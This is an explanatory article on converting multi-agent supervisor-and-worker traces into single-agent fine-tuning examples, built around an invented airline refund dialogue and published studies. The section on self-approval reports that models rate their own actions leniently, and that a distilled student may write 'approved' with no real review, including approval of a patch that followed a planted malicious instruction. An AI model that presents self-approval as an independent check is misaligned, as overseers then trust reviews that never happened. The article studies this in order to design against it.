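# Distilling multi-agent interaction traces into single-agent training examples: what is lost and what is preserved

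## What a supervisor-and-worker trace contains and what training on it does

Distilling multi-agent traces into single-agent training examples is a way to train one language model on the work of several AI agents. The agents solve a task together while software records what each one writes and does. Developers then rewrite the record as training text for the model, which will later face the same kind of task alone. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this multi-agent distillation in *Deep Research*, a survey of AI systems that search for information and write it up. They describe the teacher as a team of specialised agents, such as a planner, a tool caller and a verifier, and the student as a single model.

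A language model reads text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when software lets it act through what it writes. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". In each turn of the loop, the model writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a function and its arguments. The software runs the function and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing again. A complete run is therefore a document, and developers can train another model on it as they would on any other.

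A team consists of two or more of these loops, each with its own instructions and its own context (the text the model reads before it writes). In a supervisor-and-worker team, the worker makes the tool calls and drafts the answers, while the supervisor plans, checks, corrects or approves. The supervisor can also be a person. The trace is the full record of the run, with all messages between agents, tool calls and tool results in order.

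Most formal definitions of a trace come from work on single agents. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses

$$\tau = (s, u, (a_0, o_0), (a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_T, o_T))$$

where *s* is a system message with standing instructions, *u* describes the task, each *a* is an action the agent wrote and each *o* is the observation that came back from its environment. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, divide each step a little more finely, into a thought, an action and an observation. In both versions everything after the task description comes either from the agent or from its environment. A supervisor's message is neither, and much of the difficulty of converting a team's trace starts there.

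### An airline refund

A small invented dialogue, with round token counts, makes the parts visible. A customer asks an airline for a refund on a booking.

| Step | Author | Content | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker | Calls the booking lookup | 40 |
| 2 | Tool | Returns the booking record | 100 |
| 3 | Worker | Drafts a refund | 40 |
| 4 | Supervisor | Objects that the worker never checked the fare class, and that basic fares are not refundable | 60 |
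| 5 | Worker | Calls the fare-rule lookup | 40 |
| 6 | Tool | Returns the fare rule | 80 |
| 7 | Worker | Offers travel credit | 60 |

The trace is 420 tokens long. The worker wrote 180, the tools returned 180 and the supervisor wrote 60. It has four worker turns, which is not unusually short. *AGENTBANK* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 51,287 single-agent traces, reports an average of 3.9 turns, although two of its tasks in simulated rooms average close to 30.

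The refund in step 3 is a draft that never reaches the customer, because the supervisor reads it first. The worker's mistake therefore wastes only some tokens. A model working alone has no such check unless somebody builds one.

### What a supervisor can supply

Supervisors do several different jobs, often within one message. Anthropic has published descriptions of a few common arrangements. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), a cheaper model runs the task and consults a stronger one when it gets stuck; the stronger model returns "a plan, a correction, or a stop signal". Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a verifier that accepts a piece of work or rejects it with feedback, and a lead agent that plans the work and hands out parts of it. Between them these arrangements cover most of what a supervisor can add, which comes to five things:

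- A correction identifies an action as wrong and may supply the right one. The complaint about the unchecked fare class is a correction.
- Information is any fact the worker did not have. The supervisor's remark that basic fares are not refundable is information, though the worker could also have looked it up, and in step 6 does.
- Direction covers plans, the division of a task into parts, and the decision when to stop.
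- Approval lets the work go ahead. It may add no content at all, a single word being enough, and yet it decides whether the refund goes out.
- An independent check is a second examination by an agent that does not share the worker's context, and so does not start from the worker's assumptions.

The last of these, an independent check, depends on what the supervisor reads. The advisor in Anthropic's design reads the same context as the worker, so it can correct and direct the worker but doesn't have an independent view of the problem. The verification agent in Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) gets only the finished work, the criteria for success and the tools to test it, with no history of how the worker got there. Whether the airline supervisor provides an independent check depends on whether it read the worker's reasoning or only the draft.

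An approval in a trace is weak evidence that anyone checked the output. According to Anthropic, the most significant failure of verification agents is that they run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success. A verifier whose only criterion is whether the output is "good" will, in Anthropic's phrase, "rubber-stamp" it.

### Why people want one model in place of a team

Teams are usually distilled into a single model to reduce computation and delay. *Agent Capsules* (2026) reports that each call to an agent in a group resends the system prompt, the task context and the earlier agents' outputs in full, and adds a fixed delay for network travel, scheduling and prompt processing. The airline dialogue has the same structure. The counts below compare the team with a single model that looks up the booking, checks the fare rule and offers the credit straight away. They leave out the standing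 instructions and the customer's request, which every call would also have to read.

| | Team | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 5 | 3 |
| Tokens written | 240 | 140 |
| Tokens read | 920 | 400 |

The supervisor has to read 180 tokens to write its 60, and the worker then rereads the discarded draft and the objection in each of its two remaining calls.

Measurements of how many more tokens a team uses than a single agent vary a good deal. In Anthropic's testing, teams typically used 3 to 10 times as many on equivalent tasks. Anthropic's earlier article found that single agents used about 4 times the tokens of ordinary chat and teams about 15 times, which puts a team at a little under four times a single agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) reports roughly 2.4 times as many generated tokens. At the low end, the application in *A Multi-Agent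 LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) read 1.56 times as many tokens and wrote 1.90 times as many, and the price per question rose from 0.95 to 1.93 US cents. The overhead depends on both the number of agents and which agents read each other's messages. Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentArk* that computation can grow quadratically in densely connected teams. If every agent reads every other agent's last message, five agents make 20 readings a round and ten agents make 90.

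The evidence on delay is more mixed. In the health application, the answer took only 1.31 times as long because some of the agents ran at the same time. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a team built on a model with 8 billion parameters answered in 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 21.8 seconds for the same model alone. The single agent reread its whole growing history on every turn, while the team's agents worked from short prompts.

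A team can also cost less than a single agent. On a set of programming problems in nine languages, Anthropic's mid-sized model Sonnet cost 11.9% less per task with the larger Opus as its advisor than alone, and scored 2.7 percentage points higher. However, Sonnet ran with extended reasoning on when alone and the pair ran with it off, so some of the saving may come from that setting. Justifying distillation by cost or speed therefore requires measuring the particular team first.

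The benefit of a simpler system is harder to quantify. Each extra agent adds prompts to maintain and another point of failure, as Anthropic notes, and details get lost when agents hand work to each other. Luo and colleagues add that a team can amplify a mistake as well as catch one, since one agent's false statement becomes part of what the others read. Shi and colleagues write that distillation itself requires careful system design, substantial computation to generate the traces, and infrastructure to log and verify them. They also warn that the quality of the data can be brittle because the agents are sensitive to how developers prompt them. Most of this work is preparation, while a team's overhead recurs with every task, so distillation becomes more worthwhile the more often the student runs.

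### Chat roles

Before a model can train on a trace, the trace has to be in the format that the model reads. Chat models read a conversation as a series of messages, each with a role. The system role holds standing instructions, the user role holds the person's request, the assistant role holds what the model writes, including its tool calls, and the tool role holds the results of those calls. Hugging Face's TRL, a library for training language models, stores tool calls in a special field of the assistant's message (*TRL documentation*). The format for OpenAI's gpt-oss models adds a fifth role, "developer", for the instructions that most other formats put in the system message (OpenAI, 2025).

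Most of the airline trace fits these roles. The customer's request is a user message, the worker's four turns are assistant messages and the two lookups return tool messages. No role matches the supervisor's objection, so whoever converts the trace has to assign it one of the existing roles, rewrite it or delete it. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's format ranks the roles in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The 60-token objection would therefore outrank the worker's draft if labeled a user message and rank below it if labeled a tool message.

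### Supervised fine-tuning and the loss mask

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of an existing model to make given text more probable in a given context. Each example has a context, which the model reads, and a target, which it learns to produce. If the tokens of the whole example are *y*₁ to *y*<sub>T</sub>, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \, \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

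Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to the next token given all the earlier ones, and *m* is 1 for a target token and 0 for any other. The loss is the negative sum of the target tokens' log-probabilities. A target token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the least likely target tokens affect the parameters most.

The string of ones and zeros is the loss mask. The model still conditions on masked tokens but isn't trained to write them. Song and colleagues mask the task instructions and everything the environment returned, so only the agent's own turns are targets. Kang and colleagues also leave observations, which are the environment's output, out of the loss. Training on the booking record in step 2 would make the model more likely to write booking records of its own.

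Training software does not always do this by default. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual page for the library's fine-tuning program, a dataset of plain conversations trains the model on the entire sequence unless the developer turns on a setting that limits the loss to assistant messages. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.datasets.llm.agent_chat*, a data loader for conversations with tool calls, excludes user and tool tokens automatically. The airline trace has 420 target tokens if the model trains on the whole sequence and 180 if it trains only on assistant messages. Both counts again leave out the instructions and the customer's request, and the second assumes that the supervisor's objection is in a user or tool message.

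The formula doesn't account for the quality of the target text. The draft refund is an assistant message, so a mask based only on role keeps it as a target, and 40 of the 180 target tokens (22%) train the student to draft a refund without checking the fare. A developer can mask the draft too, which leaves 140 target tokens. The objection is a user or tool message, so it serves only as context, and the student learns to respond to criticism but not to produce it.

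Fine-tuning on agent traces predates the interest in teams of agents. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) recounts that FireAct and AgentTuning in 2023 and Agent-FLAN in 2024 each collected traces from a strong prompted model and trained smaller models on them. Song and colleagues report that the three datasets contain 1,344, 1,866 and 24,703 traces, respectively.

### When the student leaves the teacher's path

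Every context in an SFT dataset of this kind comes from the teacher's runs. In use, the student's contexts come from its own earlier actions and will sometimes differ from those in the training data, a problem known in imitation learning as distribution mismatch. One unusual action can produce a context unlike any in the training data, which makes the student's next action less reliable, and the run can drift further with each step. A student with a 5% chance of departing from the teacher's path at each step has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten steps. Anthropic reports a similar effect in its research agents, where a single failed step can send an agent down an entirely different path.

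A supervisor's messages widen the gap. In the airline trace, the worker checks the fare rule after reading the objection, so training on that step makes the check more likely when the context contains an objection. The student working alone may well draft the same hasty refund, but no objection will follow, and the trace doesn't show what to do next without one. One remedy is on-policy data, which developers build from situations the student reached. *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes earlier on-policy methods as supervising one student on traces it generated by itself, and observes that they never had to settle which role in a team a good behaviour belongs to. That question arises again when the teacher is a team.

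## Deciding whether the team has something one model can learn

Converting a team's traces makes sense only if they contain something the same model would not produce alone. Developers can check this before any training by running the model alone on the same tasks, with as much compute as the team uses, a prompt that describes the supervisor's checks, and a vote among the answers from several attempts.

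Equal compute matters because a model often does better just by generating more text. In the airline example, the team's token budget would allow a single model two attempts, or one attempt with much more reasoning. The prompt matters because one added sentence can replace some supervisors. If the airline supervisor only points out that basic fares are not refundable, that sentence belongs in the system message and no training is needed. Voting is harder to use for agents than for exam questions because five attempts at a refund could send five refunds, so the vote has to be on drafts, before the software acts on any of them.

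The comparison also needs enough tasks. With 100 tasks and a success rate near 70%, the standard error of a score is 4.6 percentage points, so a three-point lead for the team is weak evidence that the team is better.

If the single model closes the gap, its own traces are probably about as useful for training as the team's, and they contain no supervisor's turns to convert. The team's traces may still have some use, since Luo and colleagues report gains from training students on debates between agents. But the developer would have to show that students learn more from them than from the single model's traces.

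### Teams and single models on equal budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, ran this comparison on questions that require chaining several facts. They gave a single agent and five team designs the same cap on thinking tokens (intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers) and tested four models on two sets of questions. At a cap of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best team design, a debate, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6% and the best team 42.3%. Teams led clearly only at 100 tokens, which is too few for either to reason usefully.

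Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, and *M* the messages that a team's agents write from *C*. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Messages written from a text cannot reveal more about the answer than the text does. The inequality compares ideal readers, though, and a real model may miss something in *C* that a message would put in plain view. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, a team working in sequence did overtake the single agent. The argument also assumes that the messages derive from *C* alone. A supervisor with its own database falls outside it, and the experiments involved no tools.

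A team can produce traces worth keeping even if it is less accurate than a single agent on average. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 questions, only the sequential team was right on 72 and only the single agent was right on 124. On those 72, the team's reasoning covered about twice as many entities as the single agent's, and it contained the right answer in 42% of cases, compared with 13% for the single agent. A student model might learn this broader search. The drawback is that the team tended to drift away from the question on the 124 that only the single agent got right.

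In a debate, unlike a vote, the agents read each other's answers and revise their own before the final count. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two by counting five agents' votes before any discussion and again after two, three or five rounds. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared debate against both a single agent and a vote among five samples. The table gives average accuracy over seven text datasets in each study, using the best debate method and the best single-agent prompt for each model.

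| Study | Model | One agent | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 53.9% | 52.6% |
| Li and colleagues | InternLM3 8B | 60.3% | 61.3% | 61.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.3% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B | 65.3% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
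| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 66.8% | 68.7% | 68.2% |

In the first study, the vote beat every form of debate on average. In the second, debate beat the vote for four of five models, but by at most 1.3 points. The design of the debate changed scores by much more than that. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51% alone but 38.2% when one agent had to oppose the other. In Choi and colleagues' study, the arrangement closest to a supervisor was a central agent that merged the others' answers each round, and it also scored below a single agent with both models.

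Choi and colleagues give a mathematical account of why discussion adds so little. Suppose an agent's belief in the right answer is *p*, with a weight *S* behind it, and the agent reads *n* answers from others who hold the same belief. If *c* of the *n* answers are right, its new belief is (*Sp* + *c*)/(*S* + *n*). On average *c* equals *np*, so

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{Sp + np}{S + n} = p$$

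and the discussion, on average, leaves the belief where it was. A vote does improve on its members. If five agents are each right 60% of the time, independently, on a question with two possible answers, the majority is right 68% of the time.

The result depends on the assumption that wrong answers are as persuasive as right ones. This assumption fails when an agent brings evidence, such as the fare rule in step 6 of the airline trace. Choi and colleagues improved their debates by giving correct answers more influence than wrong ones.

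### What discussion changes

Traces of discussion can look more instructive than they are. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models debate 50 opinion questions and recorded each member's answer at every turn. Members ended on the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Their tone was much easier to change. Models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. A student model trained on such text could learn a way of agreeing or objecting that has little to do with whether anyone revised an answer. Opinion questions probably exaggerate the problem, since they have no right answer to move towards.

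Discussion can also lose information. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) distributed facts about news stories and moral dilemmas among agents, then counted how many important facts still appeared in any agent's message after three rounds. GPT-4.1 agents lost up to 72% of the important facts, while Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 agents lost between 22% and 38%. The agents' positions converged at the same time. The final, agreed message in a trace may therefore be a poorer record of the task than earlier messages.

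Debate can help more when the agents are different models. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested pairs of models on finding errors in other models' responses. An ideal judge that picked the right answer whenever either model had it would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model in the pair.

Actual debates recovered only part of that. The best protocol called for debaters to supply missing evidence and concede correct points. With GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, two models of similar ability, it scored 2.1 to 2.6 points above the better model alone on F2, a measure that penalises missed errors heavily. It also beat repeated sampling from one model at the same token cost. Competitive debates often scored far below a single model. So Chen and colleagues find a gain that extra sampling doesn't explain,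 but it comes from knowledge or observations that a second model adds, and the student can learn only those that appear in the text.

### Tasks with tools

Most of these tests involve no tools, whereas agent traces usually do. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team design with matched compute, using six sets of multi-step interactive tasks. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time and a single agent 34.9%. They attribute this to agents researching different sources in parallel. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, the same design cut success from 56.8% to 28.2%. The single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three turns. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every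 agent could already see.

According to Kim and colleagues, adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold is a useful but rough first screen, because their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in scores, and two of the six task sets had 20 tasks per combination, which puts the standard error of a single score near 11 points.

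Kim and colleagues also estimate that coordination failures increased work by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately with nobody checking them, and by a factor of 4.4 when they had a central coordinator. The teams' finished work failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent's. A supervisor that catches many errors in a trace may therefore be catching errors that the team itself created, which a student model working alone doesn't need to learn to catch.

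### One agent with a library of skills

Developers can also move a team's roles into one model by prompting alone, a baseline that is hard to beat. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, rewrites each agent as a skill, which is a set of instructions with a description, and a single agent can select among these skills. A maths team of a decomposer, a solver and a verifier becomes one response in three parts, each with its own heading.

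With GPT-4o mini, accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on school maths and rose from 84% to 88% on questions that combine several facts. It stayed at 100% on programming, where the test checked only for valid syntax. Token use fell by 54% and delay by about half. If a prompt does this well, there may be little reason to train on the team's traces.

Li sets three conditions for an exact conversion: the agents' work can run in sequence, they share one history, and they all use the same model. A writer and a critic that pass drafts back and forth can meet these conditions, but teams that rely on independent parallel samples, private information, opposing goals or different models cannot. The airline team meets them only if the supervisor is the same model as the worker and has read the same context.

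The approach becomes less reliable as the skill library grows. Li asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to pick the right skill for a request from a list. They chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but about 20% of the time with 200. Similar descriptions caused much of the drop. The models made no mistakes with 20 clearly distinct skills, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points when those were replaced with ten pairs of similar skills.

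Choosing a group first and then a skill within it raised GPT-4o mini's selection accuracy on large libraries from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. The skills were synthetic, and Li scored only the choice of skill, not whether the agent then completed the task. A fine-tuned student doesn't choose from a list, so the same limit may not apply to it, but a student that learns from many specialised teams could still confuse similar routines.

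### What can move into the weights

The student can learn any part of the supervisor's work that amounts to a tendency to write certain things in certain contexts, and the rest has to stay in the surrounding system. This is an inference from how training works, and it sorts the supervisor's five contributions fairly well.

The student can learn the team's corrections as habits, such as looking up the fare class before drafting a refund, rereading a draft against the rules, and fixing a mistake that shows up in a tool result. It can learn to direct its own work in much the same way, since a plan, a list of subtasks or a decision to stop is text that it can write for itself.

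Distillation does not transfer the separate contexts and parallel execution that a team uses to carry out a plan. A lead agent can give each of three workers an empty context and start them together, so three ten-second searches take ten seconds in total. The student has to read all three sets of results in one context, and the searches take thirty seconds unless its software allows parallel tool calls. The gain in financial analysis that Kim and colleagues measured depended on this kind of parallel research, so one model would probably get only part of it. It could learn to consult more sources, but its context would be longer.

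Whether the student should memorise a piece of information depends on how long it stays true. The student can memorise that basic fares are not refundable, but it will keep repeating the rule after the airline changes it, so learning to look the rule up is safer. It cannot memorise facts about a customer it hasn't met. If the supervisor could see an account note that the student will never see, training on the supervisor's conclusion teaches the student to guess. This is the problem of privileged information. Training cannot supply tools or permissions either. A student can learn to write a call to the refund system, but the call works only if somebody has connected the system and authorised the student to use it.

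The remaining two contributions, an independent check and an approval, get their value from coming from somewhere other than the worker.

### The arithmetic of an independent check

Suppose the worker errs in 20 of every 100 cases. An independent checker that misses 30% of those errors leaves 6, while the same model checking its own work and missing 80% leaves 16. These figures are invented, but the benefit of checking depends on the checker's miss rate on the cases the worker gets wrong, which can be much higher than its miss rate on errors in general. Whatever led the worker to overlook the fare class is likely to mislead the same model when it rereads the draft, and a second rereading may do no better.

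A student can make up for the lost checker only by making fewer initial errors. If its self-check misses 80% of them, it would have to err in 7.5 cases out of 100, instead of 20, to match the team's 6 remaining errors. That is plausible if a few missing habits, such as looking up the fare, cause most of the errors, but much harder if the errors are varied.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of 21 models, supports the direction of the example. For strong reasoning models, checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family, less when it came from the same family, and hardly at all when a model checked itself. These models were also more likely to accept a wrong solution if they or a model from the same family had written it.

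But using a different model does not guarantee independent errors. The 18% to 77% range from Chen and colleagues implies that the second model was also wrong on 23% to 82% of the better model's errors, a range that includes both miss rates in the example. Developers therefore need to measure how much their own two models' errors overlap before they can say how much protection the student will lose.

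### When the model approves its own work

In the team, another agent or a person releases the refund by writing "approved". Conversion can put that word into the student's own turn. The student then learns to write "approved" before it acts, as it would learn any other frequent phrase, even though nothing outside the model has approved the action. Anyone reading the log later could easily mistake the word for a real review.

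*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that models rate actions more leniently when the actions appear in their own turns. It had ten models rate code patches and other actions, with the action placed either in a user message in a fresh context or in the model's own turn.

For fixes to real software bugs, ratings in a fresh context had an AUROC of 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen working patch got a higher rating than a failing one 99% of the time. AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn, and to 0.92 when it rated the patch a turn later. In one setting, rating its own turn made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction planted in the code. More reasoning did not consistently help.

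Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference, so the bias seems to come from the structure of the conversation. This matters for conversion because an example that merges the worker's draft and the supervisor's verdict into one assistant turn has the same structure that produced the 0.89. However, none of the ten models had trained on converted team traces, so extending the result to a distilled student is an inference. Training on careful critiques might reduce the leniency, but training on traces in which nearly every draft ends in approval could well increase it.

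Developers can also miss the problem in testing. In the same conversation formats, a model rating another model's patches still reached 0.99, so a self-check that does well on a fixed set of examples may do worse on the student's own work.

Khullar and colleagues note that moving the action into a new context largely avoids the bias. For the airline, this means a second call to the student with the draft refund in a user message, which uses some of the tokens that distillation saved. The second call uses the same model, so it has the same blind spots. A rule in the refund software that blocks payments on basic fares doesn't have those blind spots, and it works regardless of what the student has written about approval.

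## Ways to write the dialogue as a single-agent example

A developer who trains on a team's traces must decide what to do with the supervisor's turns. The table lists seven ways to turn the airline dialogue into a training example. Step numbers refer to the original trace, in which the worker looks up the booking (1), reads the record (2), drafts a refund (3), reads the supervisor's objection (4), looks up the fare rule (5), reads it (6) and offers travel credit (7).

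| Format | Text the student only reads, besides the request | Target | Target tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | None | Step 7 | 60 |
| Supervisor deleted | Steps 2 and 6 | Steps 1, 3, 5 and 7 | 180 |
| Objection as the worker's own thought | Steps 2 and 6 | Steps 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 | 240 |
| Objection as a user message | Steps 2, 4 and 6 | Steps 1, 3, 5 and 7 | 180 |
| Clean solution by another model | Steps 2 and 6 | Steps 1, 5 and 7, reworded | About 140 |
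| Roles as tags | Steps 2 and 6 | Steps 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, with tags | 240 plus tags |
| Next agent only | Steps 1 to 6 | Five agent names | 5 |

Four of the formats train the student to write the mistaken draft in step 3 unless the developer masks the draft, which removes 40 tokens from the target.

### Keeping only the answer

The shortest example pairs the customer's request with the offer of travel credit. This works when the student can answer from the request alone, but the refund depends on the fare class, which is in a booking record the student never looks up. The student can therefore learn only how often refund requests end in credit. If 70% of them do in the training data, it will offer credit about 70% of the time, whatever fare the customer bought.

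Developers can put the team's reasoning before the answer. The simplest method that Luo and colleagues test trains the student on the raw reasoning from the agents' discussion, followed by the answer. In a task with tools, the example also needs the lookups and their results. The converter must then decide what to do with everything the supervisor wrote between them.

### Deleting the supervisor

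With step 4 gone, the worker drafts a refund and then looks up the fare rule for no visible reason. Suppose the supervisor objects to 20% of drafts. Without its messages, the rejected and approved drafts look alike, and only the next step differs. A student trained on these examples will look up the fare rule after about 20% of its drafts.

Whether those are the right 20% depends on the rest of the context. If the booking record contains a fare code, the student can learn to respond to the code, and deletion works well. If the supervisor objected because of something only it could see, the student will do lookups in more or less arbitrary cases.

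The student's software may also send the draft refund immediately, because there is no supervisor to hold it. Deleting step 3 along with step 4 solves this in the airline example, because nothing later in the trace depends on the draft. The same deletion would not work for a coding task in which the worker edits a file, hears an objection and edits the file again. If the first edit were deleted, the later tool results would describe a file that the student never produced.

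Developers can prepare for the deletion while the team is still running. *Agentic-Ideation* (2026) uses a team of agents to produce traces for training a single agent that proposes research ideas. The team's controller writes a public thought and a private thought, and an agent called the Oracle supplies guidance. The conversion keeps the public thought and discards the private thought and the guidance, so that the student learns to explore on its own instead of "cheating". Each step therefore still has a stated reason without the Oracle's messages. But if the guidance influenced the controller's choice, the public thought may not give the actual reason for it, and a student that has only the public thought might choose differently.

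### Turning the objection into the worker's own thought

The converter can also change "you never checked the fare class" to "I haven't checked the fare class" and put it in the worker's turn. The objection then becomes a target, so the student learns to raise it as well as to act on it.

The pronoun is easy to change, but the supervisor's other remark, that basic fares are not refundable, needs more care. If the worker says this before looking anything up, the example trains the student to state fare rules from memory. "I should check whether this fare is refundable" is safer, because the fact then comes from the lookup in step 6. This change is possible only when a tool can supply the information.

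The single-agent version loses the second reader. The objection now comes from the model that wrote the draft, in the same context, and Khullar and colleagues found that models are lenient in this arrangement.

The student also learns how often to object. If developers keep only the traces in which the supervisor found a mistake, an objection follows every draft in the training data. The student may then learn to routinely write a poor draft and correct it, which uses extra tokens and is dangerous if the draft takes effect immediately. The training data also has to include traces with approved drafts, so that the student learns that some drafts need no correction.

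### Keeping the objection as a user message

This format needs the least rewriting and gives the student exactly the text the worker had. It suits a student that will still receive criticism once deployed, for example from an employee who reviews drafts or a refund system that returns an error message, but not one that will work alone.

The user role may also already be in use for other content. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), which describes the training of a research agent, formats each trace as a conversation in which the tools' outputs are user turns. If a supervisor's objections were also user turns, the student could distinguish an instruction from a sentence on a web page only by the wording.

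Another solution is to preserve who sent each message. *Learning to Use Tools via Cooperative and Interactive Agents* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to play three agents: one that chose tools, one that wrote the code to call them and one that reviewed the work of both. The training data came from 500 tasks. The paper sorted the agents' turns by role instead of merging them, and trained a separate student for each role. The other two students therefore received the reviewer's feedback as a message from another agent, both in training and in use.

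With the open model Mixtral 8x7B in all three roles, the trained team completed 53% of a set of movie-database tasks, compared with 49% for the same team without training. A single agent completed 26%, and the best single-agent method with up to three attempts completed 45%. Training therefore added four points to a team that already did somewhat better than one agent making repeated attempts. Every task still needs all three agents, so the developer saves none of the overhead of running a team.

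### Having another model write a clean solution

A rewriting model can read the whole trace and produce the solution that the worker should have written, which is to look up the booking, check the fare rule and offer the credit. In the airline example, this is close to deleting steps 3 and 4, but the rewriting model can also add the missing connection, such as "this is a basic fare, so I'll check the refund rule before offering anything". The student then learns to check first and never trains on the hasty refund.

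A student trained only on clean solutions may make fewer mistakes, but it never practises recovering from them, so after making one it is in a situation its training data does not cover. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) warns that selecting only clean successes can remove diagnosis and recovery from the training data, whereas keeping a failed decision together with its correction can show how an agent finds and repairs a mistake.

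The rewriting model also has the whole dialogue in its input, including the later steps. It can write a confident reason for checking the fare rule because the rule's text is already there. In other cases the reason may depend on a tool result that comes three steps later, which would train the student to guess at results it hasn't seen. A rewriting model can also change the arguments of a tool call but leave the old result in place. The safest procedure is to copy the calls and results word for word, let the model rewrite only the text between them, and rerun any changed call.

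Some cleaning does not need a model. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* reports that even strong models' raw traces contain repeated text, wrong tool names, arguments that software cannot parse and failures to retry after an error, and it describes using rules to filter and clean them. Such rules can find a call to a tool that doesn't exist, but they will miss a reason that makes sense only in hindsight.

### Keeping the roles as tags

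The student can also write every agent's part in one continuous text, with tags that mark which agent each part belongs to. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) developed this format in *Chain-of-Agents*. Their student has four roles that work only with text: a thinking agent that coordinates the others, a planner, a reflection agent that criticises the work so far and a verification agent. Other roles search the web, read pages and run code. The student takes on a role by writing its opening tag.

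The traces come from OAgents, an open-source system of several agents. Each time one of the agents acts, the recording software adds a step to the trace:

$$\tau = \big((S_t, \phi_t, o_t)\big)_{t=1}^{T}$$

Here *S* is the state of the reasoning before the agent acts, *φ* is the active agent and *o* is the observation that follows. Single-agent definitions of a trace have no equivalent of *φ*, so they have no field for a supervisor's message. In the airline trace, step 4 would have the reflection agent as *φ*.

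The conversion then writes out the steps in order, repeating a cycle of thought, tool call, observation and reflection on that observation until it reaches the answer.

The loss mask excludes only the observations, so the model is trained to produce all the plans, reflections and verdicts. This format therefore turns the supervisor's words into the worker's own thoughts, except that they keep a label. All the roles also share one history, so a supervisor that originally saw only the draft now also sees all the reasoning behind it.

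Before training, the traces go through four stages of filtering:

1. The first stage removes traces with fewer than five interactions between agents and tools, on the grounds that the tasks are too simple.
2. The second removes traces with wrong answers, redundant tool inputs or ignored instructions. A language model judges the answers to search questions, tests judge the code, and a comparison with the known answer judges the mathematics.
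3. The third reduces the share of search traces that contain no reflection. For mathematics and code it removes such traces altogether.
4. The fourth increases the share of search traces in which the verification agent first gave a low score and the team then reached the right answer.

The airline trace fits the fourth stage well because a rejected draft leads to a correct offer. In the third stage, every mathematics and code example contains a reflection, so the student may learn to reflect even when there is nothing to correct.

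For web tasks, 16,433 traces remained, 8,826 for questions that combine facts and 7,607 for harder web research. The first group averages 4.35 steps per trace, which seems to conflict with a filter that removes traces with fewer than five interactions, unless the filter counts interactions differently. The size of the code and mathematics set is unclear because the text of *Chain-of-Agents* gives about 47,000 traces and its table gives 59,929. About three quarters of the traces in the table are for mathematics problems from a single source.

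### What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each added

After SFT, the student went through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded attempts at a task more likely. On web tasks, the reward was 1 if a judge model accepted the final answer and 0 otherwise. On code and mathematics tasks, the reward also required correctly formatted code. Reflection and verification were not rewarded directly, so this stage would strengthen them only where they helped the student reach the answer.

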